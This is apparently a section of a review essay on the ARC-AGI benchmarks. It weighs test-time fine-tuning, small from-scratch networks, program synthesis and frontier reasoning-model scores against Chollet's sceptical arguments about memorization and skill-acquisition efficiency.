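In *ARC Prize 2025*, the organisers attribute the winning scores of both 2024 and 2025 to test-time training. The 2025 ranking suggests that test-time training was no longer enough to set a team apart. NVARC scored almost twice as much as MindsAI, and its synthetic data is one likely reason, though the scores alone can't separate the effect of the data from that of test-time training. The LongT5 system from *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* reached 27.08% on the semi-private tasks, which is not directly comparable with the private scores. Its last few gains came from changes to training before the test. One of these changes, presenting the grids in two different reading orders, raised its score from 19.86% to 25%.

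McGovern applied the method to TRM, the seven-million-weight network that Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck later studied. TRM repeatedly revises its answer. Its original training included the test tasks' demonstration pairs from the start. McGovern instead trained it on public tasks first and adapted it afterwards, which is closer to what MindsAI did.

Combining neural networks with program search still helped in 2026. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

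The final results of 2026 were far higher. ARC Prize released them on 4 December, and four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. Tufa Labs, which had acquired MindsAI, came second and won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Reports attribute the results to symbolic reasoning and "test-time adaptation", a label that can cover search as well as changes to the weights. The winning code is public, so other researchers can switch off the fine-tuning and see how far the score falls, which they could not do with MindsAI's system in 2024.

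## The sceptics' case and the points of disagreement

Chollet commented on MindsAI's method a year before the paper appeared, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. It came out in June 2024, on the day ARC Prize launched its competition. Patel pointed out that Cole had reached 35% with a network of only 240 million weights, and asked whether such models would soon saturate the test.

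### Chollet's objection

Chollet called the fine-tuning "fascinating" and said it was working extremely well. It addressed what he considered a key limitation of language models, that a frozen model learns nothing from the task it is given. But he objected that Cole had first trained the network on millions of generated ARC tasks. He expected that a five-year-old with only core knowledge, who had never taken an IQ test, would do much better than the network.

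The objection rests on a distinction between two things that people call reasoning. A solver can recognise which stored solution fits a problem and fill in the new values, or it can build a new solution from pieces of old ones. Chollet thought that language models did the first. More training gives them more stored solutions and so more skill, but there are infinitely many possible tasks, and even millions of practice tasks cover practically none of them. In 2019 he defined intelligence in terms of how efficiently a system acquires skills. By that definition, a score of 35% after millions of practice puzzles is much weaker evidence of intelligence than the same score after none.

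On this view, the success of TTFT mainly confirms that frozen models fail. Chollet and colleagues made this argument in their 2024 report. They wrote that a network that stops learning before the test can only relate a new task to its training data, and they cited the large gap between systems with and without test-time training as evidence.

Cole and Osman would agree with much of this. They also think a frozen network is not enough. But they count the optimizer as part of deep learning, whereas Chollet and colleagues use "classical deep learning paradigm" to mean training a network and then freezing it. So part of the disagreement over whether deep learning can solve ARC is about how to define deep learning.

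Chollet's position also has a weakness, because few scores could count against it. He can attribute a low score to frozen weights and a high one to practice. But he told Patel he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts on the fly to tasks that are truly new relative to its training data. MindsAI's network adapted on the fly to hidden tasks. The main question is whether those tasks were new relative to its synthetic ones, and nobody seems to have measured that.

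In the same interview, Chollet rejected the idea that language models fail because they can't read the grids. He said that a model fine-tuned on some ARC tasks does fine on small variations of them. That is a reasonable argument that the format isn't the problem, but it doesn't address Cole and Osman's idea of framing, since fine-tuning has already trained the model to pick out what matters in those tasks.

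### Reactions to the method and to the paper

Most published reactions address the method, which other researchers knew from the leaderboard and interviews. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a podcast for the team's views. It won first place in ARC Prize's 2024 paper awards, months before Cole and Osman posted their paper.

The paper itself drew much less comment, with few direct responses and apparently no detailed published critique. One likely reason is that by June 2025 its central idea was two years old and the leading competitors already used it. ARC Prize (2025) gave the paper one of eight honourable mentions, below three main prizes and five runners-up, in a year with 90 submissions. The organisers listed its title without discussing its argument.

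The first and third paper prizes that year went to work on very small networks that had never trained on millions of synthetic tasks. These networks are more relevant to Chollet's objection than anything in Cole and Osman's experiments.

### Learning or memorization

Cole and Osman share the sceptics' worry about memorization. They note that on Mini-ImageNet, a popular test of learning from a few examples, networks do well by reusing features from earlier training and learn little during the test. They value ARC because this shortcut should fail on it.

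Cole and Osman answer the charge that ARC pre-training is the same shortcut by arguing that it instils general priors. Some of these are the core knowledge that Chollet allows. Others are the habits of checking rules and preferring simple ones, or just the expectation that each input grid comes with an output grid. Without these priors, they say, a network would use much of its processing to work out what kind of problem it had.

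The base network's scores support part of this reply. If the network had memorized complete solutions to the private tasks, it could have used them while frozen, but its direct answers solved only 5%. Pre-training may instead store many partial routines, and TTFT may help the network select and combine the right ones. The network would then be neither recalling an answer nor forming a wholly new abstraction. Chollet and colleagues describe test-time training in roughly this way. They say program search makes deep combinations of a few generic operations, while test-time training makes shallow combinations of a vast number of specialised ones. Cole and Osman's results fit this account about as well as they fit Cole and Osman's own explanation.

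The sedimentation hypothesis holds that long pre-training moves basic ARC concepts into the earliest layers. It could help settle the matter, but it is untested. One could test it by comparing networks with more and less ARC training to see at which layer symmetry or the number of objects becomes detectable, and which layers TTFT changes most. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck found that pre-training and test-time training partly substitute for each other, which does not fit easily with the hypothesis.

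There is also some evidence that training on synthetic tasks gives a network different priors from a person's. Li and colleagues sorted the public evaluation tasks by how hard people found them. Their networks did better than people on the hardest fifth but worse on the easiest. The researchers suggest that people have priors that the generated tasks did not convey.

Chollet's comparison with a child is imperfect. Patel objected that people practise too, for instance through years of school mathematics, and Chollet granted that reasoning needs memory and building blocks. A five-year-old has also spent five years watching objects move, while a network with random weights has no such experience. Chollet estimated that such a child would score over 50%, which may be too high for the harder tasks. He put average adults at about 85%, but Li and colleagues cite a study in which adults averaged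 60.2% on the public evaluation set. He is still right that children learn more efficiently, because no child needs millions of exercises in ARC's own format.

Isaac Liao's CompressARC starts each task with random weights and trains on that task alone, with no pretraining. It follows the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best explanation of data is the one that takes the least information to write down. It trains a tiny network to reproduce the known grids with as little extra information as possible, then uses the same network to produce the missing output. According to ARC Prize, CompressARC has 76,000 weights, takes about 20 minutes per task on one consumer graphics card, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

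Practice on other puzzles can't explain that 20%. But Liao built symmetries into the network's architecture, so it still contains some human knowledge. The score is also modest compared with that of Wind's search program, which solves 39% of the public evaluation tasks, though Li and colleagues note that Wind looked at those tasks while designing the program.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), the network that McGovern later adapted, reached 45% with seven million weights. *ARC Prize 2025* groups it with CompressARC as a "zero-pretraining" method that uses only examples of the task it is solving. This is true of CompressARC but misleading for TRM, which was originally trained on public tasks together with the test tasks' demonstration pairs. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, did something similar with a small transformer, the kind of network that language models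 use. He trained it from random weights on the training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden, and gave each puzzle its own learned code. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card.

| System | What it trains on | ARC-AGI-1 score | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One test task at a time | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | Public tasks and the test tasks' demonstration pairs | 45% | 8% |
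| Vakde's transformer | Public tasks and the test tasks' demonstration pairs | 44% | 7% |
| MindsAI | Language, code and synthetic tasks, then each test task | 39% (private set) | 12.64% (private set) |

MindsAI's two scores come from different versions of its system, and the private tasks it was tested on are probably harder than the public ones used for the others, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. But they show that a network can solve over 40% of the public evaluation tasks without training on millions of synthetic tasks. They are weaker evidence against Chollet's point about overlap, because Vakde himself says every concept in the evaluation set also occurs in the training set.

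On ARC-AGI-2 the small networks fell to single digits, while NVARC reached 24% with heavy use of synthetic data. Pre-training may have supplied priors that the harder tasks need, as Cole and Osman would say, or it may have supplied more overlap. The scores alone can't settle this, and neither does a more recent result from the 2026 competition. ARC Prize announced that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A network trained from scratch has had no earlier training on language, but it may still have trained on synthetic puzzles.

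### Whether the weights have to change

Chollet told Patel that Cole's approach would score 1–2% without test-time fine-tuning. The 2024 report put the ceiling for static grid prediction at 11%. Cole and Osman's frozen base and large networks scored above both figures with AIRV.

Even without voting, the 11% ceiling looks too low. Chollet and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private tasks with direct prompting, and Li and colleagues' grid-predicting network solved 29.1% of the public evaluation tasks before any test-time training. The organisers may have meant only the private set, on which commercial models could not be run. Either way, frozen models were still far behind the best systems of 2024, so Chollet was right that adaptation mattered, but he was somewhat too pessimistic about what a network could do without it.

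Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are a bigger challenge to the idea that weights have to change. After o3's success on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, later models took harder tests:

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added refinement software | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
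| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% with a provider adapter |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8%, or 97.5% with a provider adapter |

The ARC-AGI-2 rows are a year old. By December 2026 that test was close to saturated, and ARC Prize was already working on ARC-AGI-4.

ARC-AGI-3 is the more interesting case because a player has to learn each game during the test. The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified model's score initially rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July.

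Much of the later rise in scores came from letting models keep their earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that preserve the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations to fit the model's context window. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two setups at the highest reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it carried over only its own written notes, and 98.6% with a provider adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. With the adapter, it also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which is close to the kind of efficiency Chollet had asked for, ignoring everything the model learned before the test.

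As OpenAI and ARC Prize describe them, these set-ups carry notes and stored reasoning from move to move but do not retrain the model. Zeng and colleagues state explicitly that they did not change the weights, and they reached about 99% on the public games. A solver seems to need some memory of the task, but that memory need not be in the weights.

Neither side had quite ruled out written reasoning as a way for a model to adapt to a task. Chollet complained in 2024 that a frozen model's state does not adapt to the task, but a growing record of reasoning is arguably a state that does. ARC Prize's organisers now treat such reasoning as a program in ordinary language that the model keeps improving, and they class it with test-time training as a "refinement loop". Cole and Osman mention chain-of-thought prompting, an early form of written reasoning, among the lighter alternatives to updating every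 weight. For a network as small as MindsAI's, which can hardly reason at length in text, fine-tuning was probably the best option. It is also cheap. By ARC Prize's figures, the winning 2025 competition entry, which used test-time training, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per task, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per task.

The frontier scores on the first two tests may partly reflect ARC material in the training data. When the organisers ran Gemini 3 Deep Think, their prompts contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning nonetheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. *ARC Prize 2025* takes this as strong evidence that the training data included a lot of ARC material. The organisers could not tell whether developers had included it on purpose, or how much it helped.

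This is Chollet's objection to Cole, applied to the largest models. It is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, because the format was new in March 2026 and ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra on semi-private games. But developers have been able to practise on the public games since then.

### Grids or programs

Li and colleagues set out to compare induction with transduction under equal conditions. They took one language model, Llama with 8 billion weights, and fine-tuned one copy to write Python programs and another to predict grids. For the main comparison, people wrote 160 example programs, and GPT models recombined these into most of a collection of 400,000 synthetic problems. At test time, the first copy produced 20,000 programs per task, discarded those that failed to reproduce the demonstration pairs, and took the commonest answer from the rest. A combined system used the grid predictor only when no program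 fitted. On the 400 public evaluation tasks they scored as follows:

| System | Without test-time training | With test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 38.0% | Not applied |
| Grids | 29.1% | 39.25% |
| Programs, with grids as the fallback | 47.9% | 54.4% |

The combined system can get a task right only if one of its parts does, so each part must have solved at least about 60 tasks that the other missed. In smaller experiments, Li and colleagues also retrained both kinds of network from different random starting points. Two program writers tended to solve the same tasks, as did two grid predictors, but a program writer and a grid predictor overlapped much less. For example, program writers were better at counting, and grid predictors were better at judging whether a shape was more horizontal or more vertical.

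Li and colleagues write that this contradicts the findings of Cole's team, which advocated grid prediction with test-time training. Cole and Osman cite the same study as strong validation of TTFT. They are right about the fine-tuning itself, which added ten points and brought grid prediction level with programs. The pattern of strengths also fits their view that neural networks are good at the perceptual side of ARC.

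But the study doesn't support a general preference for grids. After test-time training, grid prediction led by 1.25 points, or five tasks out of 400. The benefit of test-time training also shrank from 10 points to 6.5 once programs were available, so programs could already solve some of the tasks that test-time training added. "Contradicts" is a little strong, since Cole's preferred method did slightly better, but Li and colleagues have the stronger argument. Cole and Osman had tried code only in initial trials.

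Cole and Osman also object that program synthesis requires people to build in the strategy of matching inputs to outputs and checking the result on every pair. The 160 handwritten programs behind Li and colleagues' data give this objection some support. But Cole and Osman's own task generators also depend on functions that people wrote, so reliance on human-written code hardly distinguishes the two approaches.

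Chollet and colleagues went further in the other direction, writing in 2024 that the best systems of either kind scored around 40% alone and that only a combination could compete for the top score. This is hard to reconcile with the ARChitects' 53.5%. The organisers count that entry as a combination, but they describe a language model that predicts grids. The weaker claim, that combining the two helps, has held up better, most recently when Case and Danger added their symbolic solver to NVARC's neural one.

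In 2026 the two approaches became harder to tell apart. Zeng and colleagues built software in which a language model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against earlier moves, and uses it to plan. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra turning games into logical rules and inventing a shorthand language to keep track of them. Chollet had suggested in 2019 that deep learning could solve ARC by guiding a search for programs. These systems come close to that, except that the neural network also writes the programs.
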